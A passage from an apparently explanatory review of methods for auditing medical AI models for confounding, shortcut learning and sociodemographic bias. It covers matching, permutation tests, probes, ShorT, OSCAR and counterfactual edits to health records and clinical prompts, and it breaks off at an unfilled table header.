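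The drop from 0.846 to 0.619 is good evidence that the network had relied mainly on the matched attributes. Matching showed a similar problem in the hip X-ray model described earlier. The researchers matched on all the attributes together, so the drop can't be divided among them. To isolate age, an auditor would match on age alone and then add the others one at a time.

Matching can also remove real signal. COVID-19 causes coughing, which changes the sound of the recording, so matching on cough removes some of the disease's effect. It made sense here because the researchers wanted to know what the recording adds to symptoms people can report themselves. But the matched AUC would understate the performance of a device meant to monitor patients who cannot describe their symptoms. Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, criticise the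 common habit of adjusting for every available variable on the assumption that it can't hurt.

A matched test set may still contain other confounders. The remaining AUC of 0.62 could reflect a faint sound of infection, but it could also come from background noise or unreported symptoms. Coppock and colleagues tested this by replacing each infected person's sound measurements with those of the most similar uninfected person. A simpler classifier, which had scored 0.60 on the matched set, still scored 0.55. Since every measurement now came from someone without the infection, they attribute the remaining accuracy to unmeasured confounders, though they do not consider the result conclusive.

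They also directly measured how much the recording added to a baseline model. In the simulated general population, a baseline using symptoms, age, gender, smoking, ethnicity and existing lung disease had an AUC of 0.757. The recording alone did worse, at 0.733, but adding its score to the baseline raised the AUC to 0.787. This gain is far too large to be chance. It is less clear whether it would help anyone, because when the researchers weighed infections prevented against people isolated unnecessarily, neither the baseline nor the combined model was better in all the situations they considered.

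### Formal tests for confounding

Several researchers have proposed tests that return a p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the hypothesis under test, called the null hypothesis, is true. The restricted permutation test comes from Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018), in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, and has four steps:

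1. Divide the patients into groups by the possible confounder, such as age band and sex.
2. Shuffle the labels within each group, so that every group keeps the same number of cases.
3. Retrain the model on the shuffled labels and measure its AUC on shuffled test labels.
4. Repeat many times and average the AUCs.

This shuffling breaks the link between a patient's own disease and the input but preserves the links through age and sex. Under the null hypothesis, the algorithm has not learned the confounding signal, and the average should be about 0.5. If a network could detect age perfectly from the invented X-rays, its average would be 0.80.

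Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to models that identify Parkinson's disease from 30 seconds of walking with a smartphone. Participants with the disease were usually older than those without. The models' AUCs were above 0.81. After shuffling, the average AUC was around 0.7, so the researchers rejected the null hypothesis. When they matched participants on age and gender, the average after shuffling fell to 0.5.

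The method requires age bands narrow enough to capture the effect of age. The average after shuffling was clearly lower with two bands than with four. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, a longer 2018 paper on the method, adds that the test assumes a large test set.

A deeper problem emerged a year later. Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, showed that the average after shuffling is a biased measure of confounding whenever the disease itself affects the input. For a simple linear case, the association that remains after shuffling is

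θ_XA θ_AY + θ_XY θ_AY²

where θ_XA is the effect of age on the input, θ_AY the effect of age on the disease, and θ_XY the effect of the disease on the input. Only the term θ_XA θ_AY is confounding. The other term comes partly from the disease signal, and it remains even when the input contains no trace of age.

Suppose the X-rays in the invented data reveal the shadow but nothing about age. In the older group, 80% of people have the disease, so most of the sick people are still labelled sick after shuffling. The shadow would predict the shuffled labels with an AUC of 0.57, and the test would wrongly indicate confounding. *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) makes the same criticism. The figure of 0.7 for the Parkinson's models therefore probably includes some genuine disease signal.

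*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) proposed the partial confounder test, which needs only each test patient's score, label and age, so the model doesn't have to be retrained. The null hypothesis is that the score is independent of age among patients with the same label. The test estimates how age is distributed among people with and without the disease, then shuffles the ages many times in a way that preserves the relation between age and disease but breaks any other link between age and the score. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the shuffled ages explain at least as much of the variation in scores as the real ages do.

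The test makes no assumption about the distribution of the scores, but it needs a reasonable estimate of how age depends on the label. In simulations with 1,000 people, it detected a confounder at least 94% of the time when the confounder accounted for about 4% of the variation in predictions. With 100 people, it was reasonably reliable only when the confounder accounted for about 12%, so a high p-value from a small test set is weak evidence that there is no confounding.

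Spisak tried the partial confounder test on a model that identifies autism from brain scans of 866 people. The imaging centre explained 1.9% of the variation in diagnosis but 16.9% of the variation in the model's predictions, and the test decisively rejected its null hypothesis. He also describes a full confounder test, whose null hypothesis is that the predictions are independent of the label once the confounder is known. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* explains that a p-value below 0.05 is evidence of confounding in the partial test, but in the full test it is evidence that the confounder is not the model's only source of accuracy. A model can therefore get a p-value below 0.05 in the full test even if most of its accuracy comes from age.

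Rejecting the partial test's null hypothesis does not show that a model uses age improperly. A good risk calculator that includes age will give older people higher scores than younger people with the same label. A model that does not use age may do the same if older patients tend to have more advanced disease and so clearer signs of it on the X-ray.

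## Testing whether a trained model relies on an attribute

An auditor can test whether a model that uses tabular data relies on age by changing the age column and checking whether the score changes. An X-ray has no age column, so the auditor has to examine the network's internal representation and preferably change what it encodes about age.

### What a probe can detect

The usual first step is a probe. A network passes an image through many layers, and the next-to-last one produces a list of numbers called features. The last layer computes the disease score as a weighted sum of these features. To build a probe, the auditor replaces the last layer with a new one and trains only that layer to predict age or sex. If the new layer succeeds on new patients, the features encode the attribute.

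Probes can usually recover the attribute they test for. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, recovered age, sex and race from disease models for chest X-rays, eyes and skin. But Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed that a successful probe proves little about whether the model relies on that attribute. They trained a network on 76,205 chest X-rays to detect 14 conditions and probed it for race, then ran the same probe on three other networks, two of which had not been trained on X-rays.

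| Training of the network before the probe | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Chest disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| None (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The photograph network cannot have learned to use race in diagnosis, yet race can be predicted equally well from its features and from the disease model's. The results for sex were similar, with AUCs above 0.90 for all three trained networks. An auditor who reports a probe should therefore also run it on an unrelated network. If the probe does equally well on both, training on the disease has probably not made the attribute easier to recover.

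Even a perfect probe can't establish that a model relies on an attribute. Suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two features, *u* = fluid + age and *v* = fluid − age, on suitable scales. A probe that computes (*u* − *v*)/2 recovers age exactly. If the layer that scores disease computes *u* + *v*, age cancels out and the score depends only on fluid. If it computes 1.2*u* + 0.8*v*, the score is 2 × fluid + 0.4 × age, and the model relies on age. The probe gives the same result in both cases because the features are the same.

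A probe can also succeed by detecting a disease that is more common in older people, as with detectability in the dataset audit, though the auditor can reduce this effect by holding the label fixed. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues therefore argue in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) against treating a successful probe as an explanation for unfairness.

Glocker and colleagues examined the directions in which the features varied most, using test patients resampled to balance race, age and disease rates. In the disease model, the main direction separated sick patients from healthy ones. They saw no pattern for sex or race along it, but younger patients clustered with those whose X-rays had no finding. This could mean that the network relies on age, or that younger patients' X-rays look healthier. They also warn that visual inspection could miss a weak link. Statistical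 tests did find that effusion scores were distributed differently in Black patients, and the model's sensitivity for effusion was 72% in Black patients and 78% in White patients. The features alone could not explain the difference.

### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues varied how strongly a model encodes age, rather than only observing the encoding. Their method, called shortcut testing (ShorT), trains many versions of the model and checks whether those that encode age more strongly are also less fair. They applied it to the effusion model.

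1. Add a second output layer, or head, that predicts age from the same features as the disease head.
2. Train the network on both tasks, multiplying the age head's influence on the shared layers by a number λ.
3. Repeat with 25 values of λ and five random starting points for each, which gives 125 models.
4. Freeze each model and train a fresh probe for age. Its average error in years measures the encoding.
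5. Measure how much each model's error rates vary with age.
6. Calculate the rank correlation between the results of steps 4 and 5, leaving out models with an AUC below 0.8.

Step 2 uses the way networks learn. Each head calculates how the shared layers' internal numbers, θ, should change to reduce its own error, and the training algorithm takes a small step of size η in that direction:

θ ← θ − η (∇L_disease + λ ∇L_age)

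*L* is a head's error, and ∇*L* is the direction in which that error rises fastest. When λ is 0, the age head has no influence and the model is an ordinary disease model. A positive λ makes the shared layers encode age more strongly, while a negative λ makes age harder to predict from them. By varying λ, Brown and colleagues moved the probe's error across nearly the whole range described earlier, from 6.4 to 13.6 years.

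Step 5 uses the fairness measure described earlier, the average slope of the two error curves, which Brown and colleagues call separation:

log odds of being flagged, with disease = α₁ + β₁ × age

log odds of being flagged, without disease = α₀ + β₀ × age

separation = (|β₁| + |β₀|) / 2

The 22% change per decade given earlier for a slope of 0.02 is a change in the odds of being flagged (e^0.2 = 1.22). A low false-positive rate changes by about the same proportion, but a high sensitivity changes far less. For example, a sensitivity of 80% corresponds to odds of 4, and multiplying those odds by 1.22 raises the sensitivity to only 83%.

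If a model uses age as a shortcut, probe error and separation should be negatively correlated. A larger probe error means the model encodes age more weakly, and a larger separation means the model is less fair. Weakening the encoding of a shortcut should make the model fairer, so separation should fall as probe error rises.

| Condition and training data | Age gap between patients with and without it | Correlation | p-value |
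|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, age link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, ages balanced | about 0 | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The researchers strengthened the link between age and effusion by preferentially dropping older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. They balanced the ages by dropping patients until the groups with and without effusion had about the same spread of ages. The test result changed as it should in both cases. The average AUC changed little, from 0.882 on the original data to 0.901 with the stronger link and 0.883 with balanced ages, so AUC alone would not have revealed the shortcut.

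The most persuasive evidence comes from models in which a probe could recover age about equally well. Among those with a probe error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average separation was 0.0016 after balanced training and 0.0384, 24 times as large, after training on the strengthened link.

Brown and colleagues also tested a model for an enlarged heart, with race as the attribute. They measured encoding by the probe's AUC, which rises with encoding, so here a shortcut should produce a positive correlation. The correlation was 0.469. Some of the fairer versions were as accurate as the ordinary model, which makes the case for intervention clearer than it was for effusion. On the original effusion data, the models that encoded less age were slightly fairer but also less accurate, and the correlation doesn't measure that loss of accuracy. Under Brown and colleagues' definition of a shortcut, somebody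 has to decide whether the loss was considerable.

### The acne result

Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut did not appear to be the main cause of the acne model's unfairness across ages, although the model had the warning signs of one. Patients with acne were much younger than the others, and a probe predicted age with an error of 9.6 years, compared with 7.3 for a dedicated age model and 13.3 for guessing the mean. The model's separation was 0.058 to 0.076, so the odds of being flagged changed by a factor of about two per decade of age, and the model missed acne considerably more often in older patients. However, changing the model's encoding of age did not clearly change its fairness. Acne may look different in older people, for example, or the training data may have included too few older patients with acne.

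This result shows that an unfair model with strong age encoding need not be taking an age shortcut, but it is weaker evidence that this model took none. The correlation of −0.177 is not far from the −0.224 that counted as detection for effusion. The p-value also depends on how many models the researchers train, and the same correlation across 200 models would have a p-value of about 0.01. The p-value describes consistency between training runs on one dataset and does not measure how many patients a shortcut harms. Brown and colleagues say that their test detects a shortcut without measuring its strength.

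ShorT requires a lot of computation. An auditor must train 125 full networks and then 125 probes for each combination of disease, attribute and dataset, so the three effusion rows in the table above required 375 networks. The auditor also needs the original training data and code, which a hospital buying a finished product is unlikely to have. Because the test compares many newly trained models, its conclusion applies to the training method rather than to the specific model in use.

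### Removing the attribute from frozen features

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to keep the network frozen and edit its features. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using 230,697 chest X-rays from one Boston hospital and six pretrained image networks, only two of which were trained on medical images. They used a linear equation to predict the features from a patient attribute, subtracted that prediction from the features, trained a new last layer to detect an X-ray finding, and recorded how far the AUC fell. They repeated this for ten findings and 24 attributes, 20 of which were existing illnesses.

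| Attribute | What a probe recovered | Average fall in AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUC 0.94 | below 0.001 |
| Race, Black or White | AUC 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | AUC 0.77 | 0.018 |
| Age | 56% of the variation | 0.012 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to recover but among the least useful. Across all 1,440 combinations of attribute, finding and network, how strongly the attribute was linked to the finding explained 51% of the variation in AUC loss. Among the yes-or-no attributes, encoding strength explained less than 1% more. These results support using the dataset audit to decide which attributes to test first, giving most weight to how much each one reveals about the label.

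The fall in AUC after removing "heart failure" from the features does not show whether the models lost a shortcut or part of the disease signal. Heart failure enlarges the heart and causes fluid to build up, and the models had to detect both. Removing it therefore removes some of what a radiologist would look for. Kim and colleagues also counted an illness as present if it appeared in any of the patient's hospital admissions, so some diagnoses may date from after the X-ray.

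Whether removing an attribute makes a model fairer depends partly on the measure of fairness. Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together, which lowered the AUC by 0.026 but did not narrow the differences in AUC between age groups or between the sexes. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, removed age, sex and race from the features of chest X-ray models and counted how often the models classified sick patients as healthy. This error was more common in patients under 40 than in the largest age group, but removal narrowed the gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with one network and from 13.6 to 10.1 points with another. The overall AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02.

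The two studies used different patients and classifiers, but the difference in their measures could be enough to explain why they disagree. If every older patient's score rises by the same amount, the errors at a fixed threshold change but the AUC within an age group does not. Removal did not help everyone in Askari and Golnari's experiment. With the first network, the error rate for patients aged 80 and over went from 2.7 points below the largest group's to 3.5 points above it. The gaps are averages over only three training runs.

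### Comparing where models look

Attribution maps are an attempt to show which part of an image carries the shortcut, which none of these methods does. They are heat maps, often made with Grad-CAM, that estimate how much each area of an image contributed to a prediction. An inspector can recognize a ruler or a metal token on such a map, but the signs of sex in a brain scan are not visible to the eye. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, therefore compared the maps of a disease model with those of a model trained to predict sex or race.

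Researchers trained two kinds of network, ResNet50 and SwinTransformer, on MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease and people with normal cognition. They skewed the training sets so that, for example, most people with Alzheimer's were of one sex and most healthy people were of the other, then reversed the pattern in the test set. Performance fell clearly in the experiments on sex. It fell less in the experiment on race, which had too few Black participants to create an equally strong skew.

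They then divided each brain into standard anatomical regions and ranked the regions by their average attribution. They did this for a disease model trained on the skewed data, a baseline disease model trained on data without the skew, and a model that predicted sex or race. They subtracted the baseline's ranking from each of the other two, then correlated the two sets of differences. A high correlation means that skewed training shifted the disease model's attributions towards the regions used to predict sex or race.

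| Skewed training set | ResNet50 | SwinTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| By sex, first set | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| By sex, second set | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| By race | 0.32 | 0.08 |

These correlations look stronger than they are, because the researchers subtracted the same baseline ranking from both of the rankings they compared. If three rankings are unrelated and vary equally, subtracting one from each of the other two gives differences with a correlation of 0.5. Achara and colleagues ran a permutation test that allows for this. The first set skewed by sex passed with both networks, but the second passed with neither. The race experiment passed with SwinTransformer despite a correlation of only 0.08, perhaps because that is so far below the value expected by chance. SwinTransformer's maps were also less stable. The study is good evidence that a strong skew by sex can create a shortcut in Alzheimer's models,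 but its maps support that conclusion in only some of the experiments.

In December 2025 the group published an improved method, OSCAR (Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025). OSCAR replaces the subtraction with a partial correlation. They fit a line that predicts the audited model's ranking from the baseline's, do the same for the attribute model's ranking, and correlate the parts of the two rankings that these lines don't explain. Unrelated rankings then give a correlation of about zero.

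The chest X-ray experiment used 10,000 training images. The skewed set had 4,975 images of women with effusion and 4,975 of men without it, but only 25 each of women without effusion and men with it. The baseline set had 2,500 images of each combination. On a balanced test set, the skewed ResNet50 model was right only 26% of the time in its worst group. The partial correlation between the skewed model's map and the sex model's map was 0.90 to 0.92, depending on how the researchers divided the image. It was 0.76 to 0.80 with a second network, InceptionV3, and 0.89 in a similar experiment on Alzheimer's scans. As the researchers added more images of the rare combinations, the chest X-ray correlations fell towards zero.

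A probe would have been a poor way to test whether these models relied on sex. It recovered sex from the skewed ResNet50 model with an AUC of 0.924 and from the balanced one with an AUC of 0.909. The AUCs for InceptionV3 were further apart, at 0.877 and 0.758, but the balanced model still encoded sex fairly well.

OSCAR was less successful at its other aim, locating the shortcut. On chest X-rays, it implicated regions spread widely across the image. Achara and colleagues suggest that the shadow of breast tissue may be responsible, but caution that the model may not follow such a human explanation. They checked the maps by reducing the influence of the implicated regions and increasing that of regions shared with the baseline. In photographs of faces, where they had linked hair colour to gender, accuracy in the worst group rose from 21% to 75%. On chest X-rays, it rose from 26% to 30% with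 ResNet50 and fell from 35% to 33% with InceptionV3. The maps may be correct and the adjustment too crude, but the experiment gives little reason to trust the maps to locate shortcuts in chest X-rays.

The p-values may also be too small. The researchers obtained them by shuffling the regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions of a smooth heat map tend to have similar values. Because the method removes everything the audited model shares with the baseline, it can miss a shortcut that both have learned.

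### Requirements and negative results

| Method | What the auditor needs | What a negative result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The network's features and patients' attributes | This kind of probe could not recover the attribute in these patients |
| Linear removal | The features, attributes and disease labels, and a new last layer | Information that a linear equation can remove made little difference to the chosen measure |
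| ShorT | The training data and code, and enough computing power for about 125 models | Changing the encoding did not consistently change the chosen measure of fairness |
| OSCAR | Aligned images, reliable attribution maps, enough data for a balanced baseline, and an attribute model | The audited model's map did not resemble the attribute model's beyond what the baseline explains |

A hospital that can only submit X-rays to a vendor's product and read the scores cannot use any of these methods. It has to use matched patients and comparisons within age and sex groups instead.

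A model cannot use information it lacks, but a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. Although Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity, its sensitivity isn't perfect in practice. After Askari and Golnari tried to remove sex from one network's features, a linear probe recovered it with an AUC of 0.68, but a small neural network reached 0.99. A probe can also fail across all patients and succeed among those with the same diagnosis. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the population-wide link between a model's features and chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. The features still revealed who had a tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

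Linear removal can also miss a model's reliance on an attribute. The skewed models in the OSCAR experiments clearly relied on the attribute, but removing its associated direction from their features did not affect classification performance. In Kim and colleagues' study, removing sex caused only a tiny loss of AUC. Sex may well have mattered little there, since it was only weakly linked to the findings, but the same result would not be reassuring in a dataset where sex and disease were strongly linked.

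With ShorT, the auditor should first confirm that changing λ moved the probe's error across most of the possible range. If it didn't, the test had little chance of detecting shortcut learning. The fairness measure also needs enough patients at every age.

A negative result is most useful when it comes with a margin of error. When Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age, the average gap in AUC between groups changed by 0.0003, and the 95% interval ruled out an average reduction of more than about 0.002. An auditor can compare that limit with the smallest change that would matter to patients. A p-value of 0.075 does not show how large a missed effect could be.

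## Testing models that read health records and patient descriptions

A health record usually states the patient's age, sex and existing illnesses, so an auditor can change one of them, run the model again and compare the two outputs. Researchers call the altered record a counterfactual. The test doesn't require access to the model's internal features, so a hospital can run it on a vendor's product.

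### Editing one attribute

1. Choose the attribute and its new value, for example sex from female to male, or a diabetes code from present to absent.
2. Change it everywhere. In a letter, pronouns also reveal sex. In a table, some columns depend on others. Estimated kidney function, for instance, uses age and sex, so the auditor has to recalculate it from the same creatinine result.
3. Leave every symptom, finding and measurement as it was.
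4. Run both versions for many patients. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so each version needs several runs.
5. Make some edits that should not matter, such as changing the day of the appointment, and also run the unedited record twice. If the output changes as much after these as after the edit to age, the change is noise.

For patient *i*, with the other inputs *xᵢ* held fixed, the effect of changing the attribute from *a* to *a′* is

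Δᵢ = f(xᵢ, a′) − f(xᵢ, a)

where *f* is the model's score. The average of Δ can mislead. If an edit raises the risk by ten points for half the patients and lowers it by ten for the rest, the average is zero although the attribute affected everyone. The auditor should also report how many patients cross the hospital's threshold.

Suppose the invented X-ray model received two columns, one for age group and one for the shadow. Changing "over 60" to "under 60" would lower the risk from 92% to 43% for a patient with the shadow and from 67% to 11% for a patient without it. In both cases, the change divides the odds by 16. Where age is a legitimate predictor, the auditor should compare this factor with the true factor at the hospital instead of expecting no change.

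Editing an attribute stated in a record measures only the effect of that statement. A model can be unaffected by the edit and still infer the attribute from clues elsewhere in the record.

### Impossible patients and changed answers

Editing a patient's record to test a model can describe a patient who does not exist. In the Risk of Malignancy Index, changing a woman's status from postmenopausal to premenopausal divides her score by three. A 50-year-old could have either status, but no 75-year-old is premenopausal. The formula still returns a sensible-looking score for the impossible patient, but a neural network's training data included nobody like her, and nothing in its training determined what it should return. An odd result for her is weak evidence of how the network treats real patients.

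The auditor can avoid implausible records by changing an attribute only where the data contain enough similar patients with the new value. For menopause, this limits the edits to women in midlife. The same check applies to illnesses, because removing a diabetes code from someone who takes insulin leaves a contradictory record. Removing the insulin as well would test two changes at once. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, warns that the datasets in such tests do not always resemble routine records in structure and completeness.

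Other edits produce a plausible patient but change the correct answer. Brown and colleagues note that keloids, a kind of raised scar, are more common in skin of colour, so a model that reads a description of a raised scar should respond somewhat to skin colour. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025), a study of Chinese language models, tried to avoid this problem by choosing 19 cases in which the complaint, such as headache, cough or abdominal pain, had little or no connection with patients' social characteristics. The researchers used two values each for sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, which gave 32 versions of every case, and ran each version 25 times. Choosing cases this way works better for income than for sex, because a pregnancy test is a sensible next step for a young woman with abdominal pain but not for a young man, and giving both the same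 advice would be wrong.

Clinicians should therefore compare both versions of each case before anyone runs the model and judge whether the diagnosis and next step should stay the same. Including a few edits that clearly change the answer helps check that the reviewers are reading closely. Cases on which they disagree should go in a separate group or be left out of the test.

### Importance scores when inputs overlap

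Software for building models often ranks the inputs by importance, but this ranking is not a substitute for testing the model with edited inputs. Permutation importance measures how much accuracy the model loses when an input stops carrying information. For age, the auditor shuffles the ages among patients, leaves the other columns unchanged and measures the AUC again.

Shapley values divide a single patient's prediction among the inputs. The calculation starts from the average prediction, reveals the inputs one at a time and records how far each one moves the prediction. Since the order affects the result, it averages over every possible order. With two inputs, the credit for the first is

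φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1, 2) − v(2)]

where *v* is the expected prediction when only the inputs in brackets are known. The credits add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average.

Suppose half the women in a dataset are over 50 and postmenopausal, and the other half are younger and premenopausal. The disease affects 30% of the first group and 10% of the second. Three different models fit these data equally well. Each gives every woman the correct risk for her group and has an AUC of 0.66. The Shapley values in the table are for a postmenopausal woman over 50, whose risk is ten points above the average.

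| Risk according to the model | Shapley value: age, menopause | AUC lost by shuffling age | AUC lost by shuffling menopause | AUC lost by shuffling both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, plus 20 points if over 50 | 10, 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 10%, plus 20 points if postmenopausal | 0, 10 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 10%, plus 10 points for each | 5, 5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The data give no reason to prefer one of these models over another, so which one training produces may depend on chance, such as the random starting point. An auditor worried about menopause would clear the first model, but the developers could retrain it a month later and get the second. The third model is more misleading. Shuffling either column lowers performance by only 0.04, so an auditor who disregards losses below 0.05 would clear both inputs, even though the model uses nothing else.

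Shapley values also come in two versions. The version in the table fills in an unknown input with values drawn from all the women. The other draws them from women who resemble the patient, so learning her age also reveals her menopausal status. Both inputs then receive 5 points in all three models, which makes the first model appear to use a column it ignores. An auditor therefore needs to know which version the software calculates.

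Shuffling one column also creates impossible patients. In this dataset, half the shuffled records would describe an older premenopausal woman or a younger postmenopausal one. Shuffling the two columns together, so that each woman receives another woman's age and status as a pair, avoids this and measures their joint importance. To measure what menopausal status adds beyond age, the auditor can shuffle it only among women of the same age, which again is informative only in midlife. Removing a column and retraining does not help, because the model uses the remaining column instead and the AUC stays at 0.66.

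Even when inputs don't overlap, a low importance score can hide a dangerous rule about a small group. If 2% of patients have asthma, shuffling the asthma column changes about 4% of records, so the AUC will hardly change. Editing the asthma entry in those patients' records and comparing the predictions would reveal the rule.

### Patient labels in emergency cases

With a language model, the attribute is a phrase in the patient description and the output is written advice, so the auditor compares recommendations. *Mount Sinai's Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair? (2025)* describes a test of this kind that Omar and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

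*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a test of nine models in which the clinical facts of each case stayed the same while the description of the patient changed. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. Some LGBTQIA+ groups were recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as other groups. Patients with a high income were recommended advanced scans more often than those with a low or middle income. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for the number of comparisons.

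A sixfold difference is far too large to be noise, so the models clearly relied on the labels. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences. But whether each change was wrong depends on the recommendation. Homelessness can be a good reason to keep someone in hospital overnight, because follow-up at home is impossible, but a poor reason for an invasive procedure.

Doctors rarely record an emergency patient's sexual orientation unless it seems relevant, so a model may respond partly to the mention itself. An auditor should therefore compare "gay" with "heterosexual" to test the meaning of the label, and also with no label to include the effect of mentioning it.

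Developers have since replaced the leading models of early 2025, so the figures describe systems that few hospitals would now choose. The study design is still useful. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) applied it to simulated clinic cases in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, and Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) applied it to 100 synthetic emergency cases in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*. Tessler and colleagues varied the amount of clinical detail as well as the patient descriptors. This helps because a legitimate risk factor should matter less once the examination has settled the diagnosis. If a descriptor changes the advice just as much in a fully described case, it is harder to defend as a sensible prior.

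A fixed list of edits can miss combinations that nobody thought to try. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (2026) therefore tests models for bias and other faults with adversarial agents, programs that search for changes that make a model fail. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This method is good at finding weaknesses, but the resulting failure rate is not an estimate of how often a model fails on ordinary patients, because the cases are selected to make it fail.

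### A null result from ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, 2026) reports a test of the tool's advice on how urgently to seek care. The researchers presented 60 clinician-written cases under 16 conditions each, which produced 960 responses.

The patient's race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect. But with only 60 separate cases, a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed, and the margins of error were wide enough to include differences that would matter to patients. The result therefore does not show that the product is unaffected by these factors.

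The test could detect a large effect. When family or friends in the description played down the symptoms, the odds of a changed recommendation in borderline cases were 11.7 times as high (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most changes were towards less urgent care. An edit known to change the output is worth including in any audit. Without one, finding no effect of race could mean either that race doesn't affect the model's output or that the test was too weak to detect an effect.

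### Social and demographic cues in exam questions

Exam questions have an agreed right answer, which recommendations often lack. In *MedQA-MM* (September 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues examined 7,706 multiple-choice medical questions that come with images. They looked for questions whose text included a social or demographic cue that wasn't needed for the answer, such as ethnicity, migration, occupation, housing, substance use or sex. In 302 questions, they could delete or neutralize the cue without changing the image, the options or the core medical facts. They then ran 17 model configurations ten times on each version of these questions.

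If a model had been leaning on the cue, its accuracy should fall when the cue goes.

| Model family | Configurations | Average change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 | 6 | −1.29 |
| Qwen3-VL | 5 | +0.05 |
| MedGemma | 3 | +0.26 |

Scores fell by an average of about 0.4 points across all 17 configurations, or roughly one question in the 302. Medical experts reviewed 50 of the edits and judged all of them valid, but with a sample of that size, up to about 6% of the full set could still be faulty. A couple of faulty edits could account for the entire average fall.

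The average change in accuracy obscures differences between models. GPT-5.4 lost accuracy, while its smaller version, GPT-5.4 mini, gained nearly the same amount. The smallest Qwen3.5 model's accuracy fell by 3.08 points. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured harmful reliance, which is how often, among answers whose explanations used the cue, the model was right on the original question but wrong on the neutral one. The share was 20.4% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model, 15.2% for GPT-5.4 and 2.8% for the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma.

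These shares are hard to interpret because a model can get the first version right and the second wrong by chance. A weak model that gets any question right 30% of the time at random, whatever the cue, will do this in 21% of cases (0.3 × 0.7), which is about what the smallest Qwen3.5 model scored. Running the original question twice would show how much of each share is chance. Wang and colleagues included a similar control in a separate experiment on the wording of the answer options. In 21 questions where the text had not changed, the models chose the correct option 0.27 points less often, with an interval that included zero.

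The share was 18.5% for cues about race, ethnicity and origin, and 12.1% for cues about sex, gender and reproductive context. The second figure comes from 4 of 33 answers, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 27%, even if the answers were independent. The listed cues did not include age, and Wang and colleagues warn against treating the experiment as a general test of demographic bias.

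Changing the length of the answer options, an edit with no medical content, had a much larger effect. In 306 questions where the correct option was the longest, the researchers lengthened one or two wrong options, and accuracy fell by an average of 6.58 points. Models could also answer many questions without the image. Thirteen configurations of openly available models averaged 62.6% with all inputs and 54.0% without the image. These models appear to rely more on the form of the exam than on the social cues.

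The tested model versions were already becoming outdated when the study appeared. The researchers used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol to prepare control edits and analyse errors, but did not test it.

### Misleading details given to clinicians and models

People also respond to irrelevant details, so it is useful to compare a model with the doctors it would assist. The preprint *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI* (Nadkarni and Omar, 2026) does this. The details it added concerned travel, exposure, occupation or family history, so the results apply to age and sex only by analogy. Family history of disease, however, is a common column in health records.

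Each case had four possible diagnoses. One was the most probable, and another was a lure, a less probable diagnosis that the added detail would bring to mind. In one example, a 22-year-old man has had fever, cough and aching muscles for five days, and the added detail is that he returned from Nigeria about a week ago. The intended answer is an ordinary respiratory infection, and the lure is malaria.

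The 47 clinicians, including medical students, each answered 24 questions drawn from 21 cases, half with the detail and half without. The researchers gave the same cases to 22 language models.

| Who answered | Chose the lure without the detail | Chose the lure with it | Correct without the detail | Correct with it |
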